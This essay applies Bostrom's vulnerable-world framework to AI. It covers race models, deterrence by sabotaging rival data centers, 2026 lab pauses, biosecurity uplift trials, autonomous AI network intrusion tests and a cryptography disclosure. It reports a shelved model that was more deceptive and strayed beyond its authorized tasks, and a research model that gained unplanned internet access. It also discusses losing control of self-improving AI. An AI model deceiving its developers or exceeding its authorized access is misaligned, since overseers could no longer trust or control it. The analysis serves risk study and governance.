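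### World government as danger and remedy

In 2002 Bostrom included world government in his list of disasters. He described a religious or ecological movement that took over the world and used surveillance or mind control to prevent any revolt. The result would be a crunch if the movement stopped technological progress forever, or a shriek if it allowed posthumanity but only a small part of the good that posthumanity could achieve. In 2019 he presented global governance and intensive surveillance as the main remedies for a vulnerable world.

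The two papers overlap despite this change. In 2002 Bostrom also recommended an international security system that could prevent arms races, and he listed surveillance among the technologies worth promoting. In a note, he conceded that dictators could misuse surveillance and favored letting citizens watch the agencies that watch them. In the appendix, he suggested that only a "singleton", a single decision-making agency at the highest level, might be able to stop competition from eroding human values. It could be a democratic world government with great internal diversity. In 2019 he still acknowledged the danger of a captured world government.

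Both papers therefore treat world government as a possible cause of disaster and a possible protection against it. A government strong enough to solve the worst coordination problems might also be strong enough to make its own mistakes permanent, so it may not be enough to say that a good world government would help and a bad one would be a catastrophe. Bostrom does not resolve this tension.

The lower threshold used in 2019 makes the comparison harder. In 2002 Bostrom proposed "Maxipok", a rule of thumb that says to maximize the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. Suppose a world government would remove a 50 per cent chance of devastation but create a 2 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. Under Maxipok, the government would be worth having only if more than 4 per cent of such devastations would otherwise have led to a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Someone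 who gave more weight to the billion or more deaths might accept the government even if that share were much lower.

We can't make such a choice using the 2019 types alone. They describe the danger that a world government might prevent, but we also need the 2002 classes to compare a recoverable disaster with an irreversible tyranny. Bostrom combines the two schemes when he rejects a complete halt to invention. A halt would prevent new vulnerabilities of every type, but he considers it an existential catastrophe in its own right and places it in the class "permanent stagnation", from his 2013 paper.

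## AI races as a Type-2a vulnerability

Bostrom's real-world example of a Type-2a gamble is a race to build superintelligence. In a note to the 2019 paper, he describes a leading developer that must either launch its AI before it is safe or give up the lead to a competitor willing to take greater risks. An early launch would create a risk externality for everyone else. The developer is in a similar position to the Manhattan Project's leaders in the version of "Castle Bravissimo" where the risk is known.

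This placement assumes the developer knows about the danger. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, Vold and Harris (2021) make a similar distinction. They treat unintended behavior by AI systems as an accidental risk and an AI arms race as a structural one, because the technology changes the political and military situation in which people make decisions.

### A model of the race

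Bostrom's note cites *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which presents a mathematical model of *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

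A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team scores 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The teams don't care who wins when *e* is 0, and a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by dropping its own safety below *s* − Δ. Winning that way has an expected value of almost *s* − Δ, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore holds back as long as

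*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ/*e* without giving the follower a reason to overtake. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, that maximum is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the follower could overtake with a safety level just under 0.4. Its expected payoff would then be just under 0.4, compared with 0.3 if it let the leader win. With enmity of 0.25, the leader's maximum safety level rises to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent.

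Armstrong and colleagues also vary the number of teams and what the teams know. The table shows the results of their formulas for a case where µ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if no team knows any capability | Disaster if each knows only its own | Disaster if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 per cent | 56 per cent | 42 per cent |
| 2 | 1 | 50 per cent | 67 per cent | 67 per cent |
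| 5 | 0.5 | 60 per cent | 72 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 5 | 1 | 80 per cent | 83 per cent | 83 per cent |

More enmity always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. With five teams instead of two, the average gap between the best two shrinks from 0.33 to 0.17, so the leader has less room for precautions. But adding teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. If µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 to 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

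Surprisingly, a race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut precautions. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI teams in 2013 largely did not know their own capability, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. On this reasoning, a race should become more dangerous as teams learn how close they are to finishing.

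### What the result depends on

The model assumes that the first powerful AI determines the whole outcome, that only the winner's precautions matter, that each added precaution slows a team by the same amount, and that all teams feel the same enmity toward one another. It also assumes that an AI built with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster.

The last assumption has the largest effect on the numbers. Suppose an AI built with no precautions had only a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the follower would give up every precaution to win, so the leader could keep a safety level of only 0.2. The teams would take fewer precautions than before, but the chance of disaster would fall from 60 per cent to 8 per cent.

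A single gamble at 8 per cent would not make devastation extremely likely, but developers may gamble more than once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that a later, stronger system might be unsafe even if the first powerful one is safe.

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also describe a danger of racing that the model leaves out. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it. They will know less about safety by the time systems reach any given level of capability, even if nobody skips a precaution at the end.

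### Launching a system nobody can control

AI could fit the Type-2a definition in three ways, and Bostrom's note describes the first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, explain in more detail how a government might come to accept the gamble. They imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Its developer makes 10,000 copies, which design the next generation without human help. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year.

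Hendrycks and colleagues think that losing control of this process is "highly likely and the default" if people start it at full speed. But a state that kept control might gain a lasting advantage over every rival, so officials might accept a risk of 10 per cent or more rather than fall behind. They compare this with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Even a 10 per cent risk would be tens of thousands of times the limit that Arthur Compton recalled setting for the risk of igniting the atmosphere.

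If they are right about the default, a single launch could make the world vulnerable in Bostrom's strict sense. But their estimate is a judgment about systems that don't yet exist, and they give no calculation for it.

### Weakening nuclear deterrence

Even if people keep control of AI, it could also recreate the conditions of "safe first strike". AI analysis of sensor data might reveal where submarines and mobile missile launchers are hiding. Swarms of autonomous weapons might destroy command centers before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and colleagues add that AI might enable a missile defense good enough to stop retaliation, or deceptions that leave a government unsure what its enemy is doing.

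Deterrence could weaken well before such systems worked perfectly. Suppose that AI gave an attacker an 80 per cent chance of destroying the other side's forces before they could retaliate. Under the invented values from the earlier illustration of a first strike, striking would become the better choice once a government put the chance of being attacked above about 43 per cent. If forces were fully secure, striking would never be the better choice under those values. A government that wrongly believed a rival had such a system might also move its missiles closer to hair-trigger alert.

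Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry about AI advice to commanders. They cite tests from 2024 in which language models tended toward nuclear escalation, though those models are now long out of date. Faster decisions would leave leaders less time to use a hotline. They concede that a well-trained system might be more reliable than the officers it advised.

An agreement not to build superintelligence would leave much of this danger in place, because narrower military systems could still find submarines or guide drones. Protection would have to come from arms control or from forces that remain hard to find.

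### Attacking a rival's project

The third route begins with the belief that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate everyone else. A government that believes this has a reason to attack a rival before the rival finishes. Hendrycks and colleagues cite as precedents that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s.

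Destroying a data center would not devastate civilization, so this route fits Type-2a only if the attack leads to a much larger war, which is plausible between nuclear powers. But Hendrycks and colleagues see the same threat of attack as the best available protection. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A state could expect its rivals to disable any project meant to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, so it would have little reason to start one.

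The attacks could start with spying, then move to secret sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. If that didn't work, a rival could openly launch cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at it. Burying the data center would offer only limited protection. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long, and spies or saboteurs could still get in.

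They argue that this balance already exists and that states need only recognize it and keep it stable. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make clear in advance which actions would provoke which responses, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals inspect them. They expect this to produce a stalemate that delays superintelligence.

### Threats or agreements

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that deterrence might buy time but doubt that it would last. Better algorithms and chips will eventually allow developers to train dangerous systems without huge data centers, which are the easiest targets. Developers may also use AI to fix their own security flaws. If hacking and sabotage stopped working, only missiles would be left, and a government might fire them at a building because it misjudged what its rival was training there.

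The event that triggers nuclear retaliation is recognizable, but MAIM would require governments to agree on when an AI project had become too dangerous, and that point would keep moving. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether MAIM or an unrestrained race carries the greater risk of nuclear war.

They prefer international agreements, which could set common safety tests or, if the danger seemed too great, ban the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. They point out that rivals cooperated substantially during the Cold War. But they admit that few concrete proposals exist for enforcing such an agreement, beyond familiar measures like economic sanctions.

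Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt for this reason. A halt would forbid abilities that armed forces want, such as hacking, and without inspection each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, is more pessimistic. He compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in eight respects, including how easily inspectors can detect cheating and how hard it is to separate civilian from military uses, and finds AI harder to control in every one.

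Despite this dispute, both remedies require a state to know what happens inside foreign data centers. Otherwise it can't deter a secret project or enforce a treaty against it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine a rival's code on site and report only whether it complied with the rules. Keeping the rival's capability secret would matter because, in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams that learn how capable their rivals are may take more risks.

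### Restraint and its limits in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. For The Decoder, the key point was the statement's claim that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

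This is close to the dilemma in Bostrom's note, and the developers themselves described it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting although both would gain from cooperating. Amodei's position contains the same tension. The software developer Willison (2026) notes that shortly before the statement appeared, Amodei had again warned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the United States.

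OpenAI did slow down alone. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold after finding signs that its upcoming model, Astra, might pose a critical cybersecurity risk. It also introduced automatic monitoring. Fortune (2026) reports that staff must immediately pause the training run or test if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. According to SmarterX, an AI education company, the monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored models need to run.

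Anthropic did not join the pause. It had said a few days earlier that its safeguards, if followed, made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and that neither was stopping.

OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a system behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

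These decisions count against the bleakest view of the race. Dasdan wrote in December 2025 that voluntary pauses "fail to materialize", but one occurred within eight months. However, a company that pauses for two weeks loses its lead only if a rival is less than two weeks behind. Shelving a finished model is a larger sacrifice and better evidence of restraint, but OpenAI had commercial reasons to do it. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. Customers would not want such a product. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause.

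A company that stops because continuing would hurt its own business is following its existing incentives. A case would test Bostrom's dilemma only if caution made the company lose its place in the race and mostly benefited others. Nothing OpenAI did in 2026 clearly fits that description. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, about seven weeks after news that it had shelved GPT-6.1.

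The agreements of 2026 were also weak. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Anthropic introduced its flagship model Claude Fable 5.2 on the same day.

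The absences from the agreement matter more than its vague wording, since governments can tighten a weak agreement later. A developer that follows strict rules gains little protection if its strongest competitors are not bound by them. In the model, it would be a team that chose a high safety level and so became easier to overtake.

### Whether there is a race to win

Some critics doubt that concern about danger motivates the companies' talk of slowing down. Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, argues that the large American AI companies would love to stop competing with one another and to be protected from China, and that warnings about superintelligence may help them achieve both. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that many company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that independent experts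 are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe.

Alexander has good evidence that the fear is sincere, but a slowdown could also suit the companies that are ahead. The dispute matters less for the classification than it seems to, because companies that want relief from competition must be under competitive pressure, which a Type-2a vulnerability requires.

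Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raised a more serious doubt in 2025, arguing that the race between states had not begun. Governments were investing fairly little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers published their models for anyone to download. They also cited Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no good evidence that China was racing to build AGI. If no race has begun, American leaders could start one by talking about a race they must win.

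They model the choice as a game between two states and revise the values in two steps. First they lower the value of both states racing, because of the dangers. Then they lower the value of racing alone, because the winner may not be able to dominate the loser. A lead of one generation might not be enough, and the loser could catch up by stealing the winner's model.

| Values for one state | It races alone | Neither races | Both race | Only the other races |
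|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still weakly dominant, because under the final values a state that races never does worse than one that holds back, and does better if its rival races. Their case therefore depends on the further claim that holding back makes the rival less likely to race.

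On the table's values, if the rival races with probability *r*₁ when this state races and *r*₀ when it holds back, racing has an expected value of 3 − 2*r*₁ and holding back has one of 3 − 3*r*₀. Restraint is therefore better when *r*₀ is less than two-thirds of *r*₁. If racing made the rival 90 per cent likely to race, holding back would have to lower that figure below 60 per cent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against taking the exact values seriously, but the calculation shows that restraint must make the rival considerably less likely to race. Treaties, inspections and threats might achieve this, but a government's good example probably wouldn't be enough.

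Sharing technology is another possible way out of a race. An article in Lawfare argues that a state could copy its best model for its rival at almost no cost, which would leave nothing to race for. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, analyze a more limited bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. They find that this can prevent a race, but when the rewards of winning are high, it works only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too small nor too large.

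The formula Δ/*e* helps explain why a leader that shares its research during a race makes the race more dangerous, since sharing reduces the gap. A believable promise to share the finished system reduces enmity, because the loser has less to fear. But governments would find such a promise hard to believe, since the winner could break it once it had the more powerful AI.

### Buying shares in the winner

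Bostrom (2025) has since proposed lowering the stakes through ordinary property law in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. Companies developing AGI would sell shares to investors worldwide, including the governments of the host country's rivals. One country might own up to 20 per cent of a company. The host government would still set safety rules, but would promise not to nationalize the company or force foreigners to sell.

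Rivals would then share the profits and have some say in the company's decisions, which might make them less eager to race or commit sabotage. Bostrom compares this with an American government project, which would exclude about 96 per cent of the world's people from ownership. His plan is much more modest than the strong global governance he considered in 2019. He chose it partly because it is close to how AI companies already operate, so governments could adopt it quickly.

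Bostrom admits that share ownership is "certainly not enough" at present to make America's rivals give up their own projects. They would still fear that the United States might refuse to sell them its best systems, and profits would do little to make up for military weakness. The plan also does little to reduce competition if there are several companies. Having a single company would solve that problem but concentrate a great deal of power, and Bostrom does not choose between the two options.

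In the model's terms, owning part of a rival reduces enmity. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, shares that offset a tenth of the loss from a rival's victory would raise the leader's safety level only from 0.40 to 0.44. Raising it to 0.8 would require shares that offset half the loss.

Bostrom can imagine the shares making the difference. If it became overwhelmingly clear that racing carried an extreme risk of human extinction, even a great power might slow down alone and rely on the project it partly owned. Fear of the disaster would probably do more than the shares to make it slow down. In the earlier calculation, the leader could keep a safety level of 0.4 when an AI built without precautions was certain to cause disaster, but only 0.2 when the risk was 10 per cent.

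## Does AI put mass destruction within reach of small groups?

Even if companies and governments stopped racing, AI might let small groups cause destruction that only states can cause today. AI could itself be a Type-1 technology, letting members of the apocalyptic residual devastate civilization with materials and equipment they can already get. Or it could speed up the discovery of another Type-1 technology, such as a simple recipe for a weapon that nobody has thought of. Tests of current models provide a good deal of evidence about what attackers could do with AI now, but much less about what AI might help people discover.

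### What AI would have to change

A Type-1 vulnerability requires enough people who want mass destruction, a high enough chance that they succeed, and enough damage from each success. AI would most obviously affect the chance of success. Aum Shinrikyo had the will, the money and some trained scientists, yet it killed only dozens of people. Nielsen warned in his 2025 talk that very capable AI may greatly increase "the supply of apocalyptic competence".

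The amount AI adds to the risk depends on how likely attackers already are to succeed. Suppose 8,200 people each try once to release a pathogen, and one success is enough to devastate civilization. If each has a one in a million chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.8 per cent. AI that made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed would raise this to 1.1 per cent. If each has a one in 10,000 chance, the same improvement would raise the overall chance from 56 to 68 per cent. A tenfold improvement would raise the overall chance to 8 per cent in the first case and almost 100 per cent in the second.

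### Novices in the laboratory

AI seems most likely to create a Type-1 vulnerability in biology, because a pathogen can spread by itself. Two early studies were reassuring, but they tested only planning on paper, with models that are now long out of date. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet alone. An exercise by the research organization RAND found no significant difference in viability between attack plans made with and without AI.

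A much more realistic trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and 76 to use only the internet. Everyone worked in a fully equipped laboratory without human guidance. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the core tasks.

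So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a real benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled all the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

One explanation for the weak result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire only by doing. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the participants' conversations and notebooks and found another. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials before doing any hands-on work, and the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. But many of them had requested a mix of right and wrong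 materials. In their last attempt, only 29 used the right materials and the right method, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on step could therefore be as high as 41 per cent, about twice what the original count implied.

Much of the failure therefore came from bad advice on a step that requires only a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The 29 people may have been more able than the rest, so 41 per cent is probably too high for novices in general. Even so, the 2025 trial probably underestimates what current models could do for a beginner.

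AI already helps novices much more on tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four sets that experts had taken. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them.

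Biologists disagree about how much protection the remaining practical difficulties offer. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest kinds of misuse require only basic laboratory skills, so society shouldn't rely on attackers' inexperience. Chan and colleagues consider physical work a substantial barrier. They expect AI to help lone attackers mainly with information, whereas an organized group could combine that information with skilled members and equipment. The trial also supplied a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build, and it stopped well short of a weapon, which the attacker would still have to produce in quantity and release effectively.

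### Expert scores and precautionary safeguards

AI companies strengthened their safeguards before anyone had shown that a model could help a novice make a weapon from start to finish. In May 2025, Anthropic added real-time conversation filters and tighter security against model theft for Claude Opus 4. It explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it could no longer rule out the danger as clearly as it had for earlier models.

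OpenAI takes a similar approach. Its "High" level for biology means a model could meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the model's scores on four tests of laboratory troubleshooting and know-how, each with a threshold based on the performance of human experts. Because the model refuses some questions, OpenAI also calculates an upper limit by counting every refusal as correct.

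| What the questions test | Expert threshold | GPT-6 Astra | If refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in virology experiments | 31 per cent | 56 per cent | 63 per cent |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54 per cent | 41 per cent | 45 per cent |
| Obscure practical knowledge | 80 per cent | 63 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36 per cent | 48 per cent | 63 per cent |

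OpenAI counts three of the four thresholds as passed and, as a precaution, treats the model as High. It adds that further laboratory trials might change this conclusion. The scores are good evidence that a user can get expert answers from the model, but answering a question about a failed experiment is easier than running the experiment.

AI help with known pathogens could lead to a terrible attack that still fell short of civilizational devastation. The 1918 influenza killed perhaps 50 million of the world's 1.8 billion people, or less than 3 per cent, while Bostrom's threshold is 15 per cent. A Type-1 vulnerability would therefore probably require something worse than any modern pandemic. AI that could help create such a threat would be closer to OpenAI's "Critical" level, at which a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole engineering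 process without people.

GPT-6 Astra didn't reach the threshold on any of OpenAI's four current tests for that level. The tests are indirect, since the model has to predict, for example, how a change to a protein affects its function, and OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI also asked two leading experts on pandemics to try to get ideas for new threats from a version without safeguards. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes their verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats.

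Researchers have used specialized AI models, trained on genetic sequences, to design complete viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. The blogger eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, objects that the researchers had trained their model heavily on close relatives of one known virus, and compares the result to reciting a famous poem with small changes. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that scientists then made and tested. Novelty alone would not make such a pathogen dangerous, because it would need several other properties at once, including the ability to spread between people and evade immunity.

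Some observers worry more about trained attackers than about novices. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that raised concerns about misuse. Anthropic blocked the conversations voluntarily, and Gounder points out that no law limits such use. A company can't easily tell a scientist with bad intentions from one working on a vaccine, since both may ask the same questions.

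### Attacks on computer networks

Cyberattacks need no laboratory, so an AI agent can carry out the whole attack. On 1 December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published a test of this ability on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), security specialists had reviewed the network's design and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. The quickest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The institute gives a median cost of $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded.

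Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and an error in the setup gave the model extra access at the start. The lack of defenders probably matters most, because a good team might notice an intruder within five hours. The extra access matters less, since real attackers often start with a stolen password. The safeguards would obstruct an ordinary customer but not somebody with a stolen copy of the model.

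Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a separate test on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". OpenAI nonetheless rates GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

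Attackers are already using AI. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but used no new methods, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agency also urged organizations to reassess their resilience after the test on Zero Energy.

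The harm from AI hacking is serious but far from civilizational devastation. The White House put the damage from NotPetya, a 2017 attack that spread through companies around the world, at about $10 billion. In a world economy of $115 trillion, reaching Bostrom's economic threshold would require losses equal to about 5,750 such attacks every year for more than a decade. Companies would also have to go that whole time without repairing or replacing their systems. On present evidence, AI hacking is a gray ball.

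AI does, however, weaken the protection that comes from attackers being rare. The earlier calculation was based on one attack per person, which is reasonable for someone building a bomb, but an attacker with an AI agent can run many copies of it. At $168 per attempt, $1 million would pay for about 6,000 attempts, so a handful of people could do what once took a large organization. If they hit power, water and payment systems together, the damage could spread through the kind of hidden connections that Manheim describes. Civilization would be vulnerable if such failures reinforced one another faster than people could repair them, but neither the test results nor the attacks so far provide evidence that they would.

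### Danger from an obedient machine

Nielsen argued in 2025 that the basic danger of superintelligent systems that can act in the physical world is the power they would confer, whether people or the systems themselves wield it. An AI that always obeyed its user could still help that user find a recipe for ruin.

He starts from the claim that a deep understanding of nature is useful for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics led to modern electronics and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons. People will want AI that discovers powerful truths, and in searching for them it will also come across dangerous ones.

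Developers can train a model to withhold those truths, but Nielsen doubts that everyone will. The goal of understanding reality as deeply as possible is clear, but people disagree about which truths are too dangerous to reveal. Armed forces and people who publish models for anyone to use may reject restricted models. Restrictions can also be cheap to remove. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent.

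Nielsen concludes that alignment work can increase the danger. Training with human feedback made early chatbots polite enough to sell, and the success of ChatGPT then attracted money and talent to the race for superintelligence. He believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong.

This last step is the weakest. The same research produced the refusals and monitoring that now make it harder for attackers to misuse the best models, and Nielsen accepts that it reduces some risks. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how much it speeds up AI and on what people do with the time it gains, and he measures neither. His main point, that one company's well-behaved model can't protect the world if an equally capable model will help anyone, doesn't depend on that judgment.

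Nielsen says the best objection to his view is that societies have usually dealt with new dangers as they appeared. They controlled ozone-destroying chemicals and slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, and they would have AI to help with the next problem. He imagines asking people in 5000 BCE what would happen if everyone had 1,000 times as much destructive power. They would have expected ruin, but people developed laws and better governments. He replies that this approach works only if institutions improve as fast as the dangers grow, which may not happen.

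### A century of discovery in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse explain why institutions might fall behind by imagining the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The first atomic test would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. For decision-makers, this would be like living through the actual century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

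Faster discovery draws any black balls from the urn sooner, but doesn't by itself add more. Suppose a century of research carries a 10 per cent chance of producing one. Compressing that research into a decade leaves the total risk unchanged but raises the annual risk from about 0.1 to about 1 per cent. The greater harm is that governments have less time to prepare. If a defense takes five years to build, a 20-year gap would be long enough, but the same gap compressed to two years would not. Nielsen adds that AI might also find recipes that people would never have discovered, which would raise the total risk.

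Not all the weapons that worry MacAskill and Moorhouse would be within a small group's reach. A much larger nuclear arsenal would need a much larger industry, so it belongs with Type-2a. Tiny armed drones are a better candidate for Type-1. By their estimate, enough insect-sized drones to kill everyone on Earth would fit in one large aircraft hangar, and someone might build them quickly and in secret.

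Physical bottlenecks would slow some discoveries and block others. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) argue that AI could replace some of the specialists a state needs to design and hide a nuclear bomb. But making plutonium or enriched uranium still requires facilities that inspectors and satellites have a good chance of detecting, and Allison and Herzog think detection currently has the advantage over concealment. Small groups would find the material even harder to obtain than states do. AI would bring the world close to "easy nukes" only if it found a much simpler way to make the material, or a bomb that didn't need it, and nobody knows whether either is possible.

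### Can anyone hold a discovery back?

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, 2026). This is a first test of whether developers can contain a dangerous discovery. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

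In some ways this went better than Szilard's attempt at secrecy in the "easy nukes" story, because two companies controlled both the models and the results and could brief officials privately. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Replacement standards also already existed. The Financial Times reported that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance.

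But two companies made such discoveries separately and at about the same time, which suggests that a third could do so. Other researchers also know from the announcement that there is something to find. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, favors careful disclosure but warns that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. The companies announced no pause in their statement, though they said they had restricted access to the findings.

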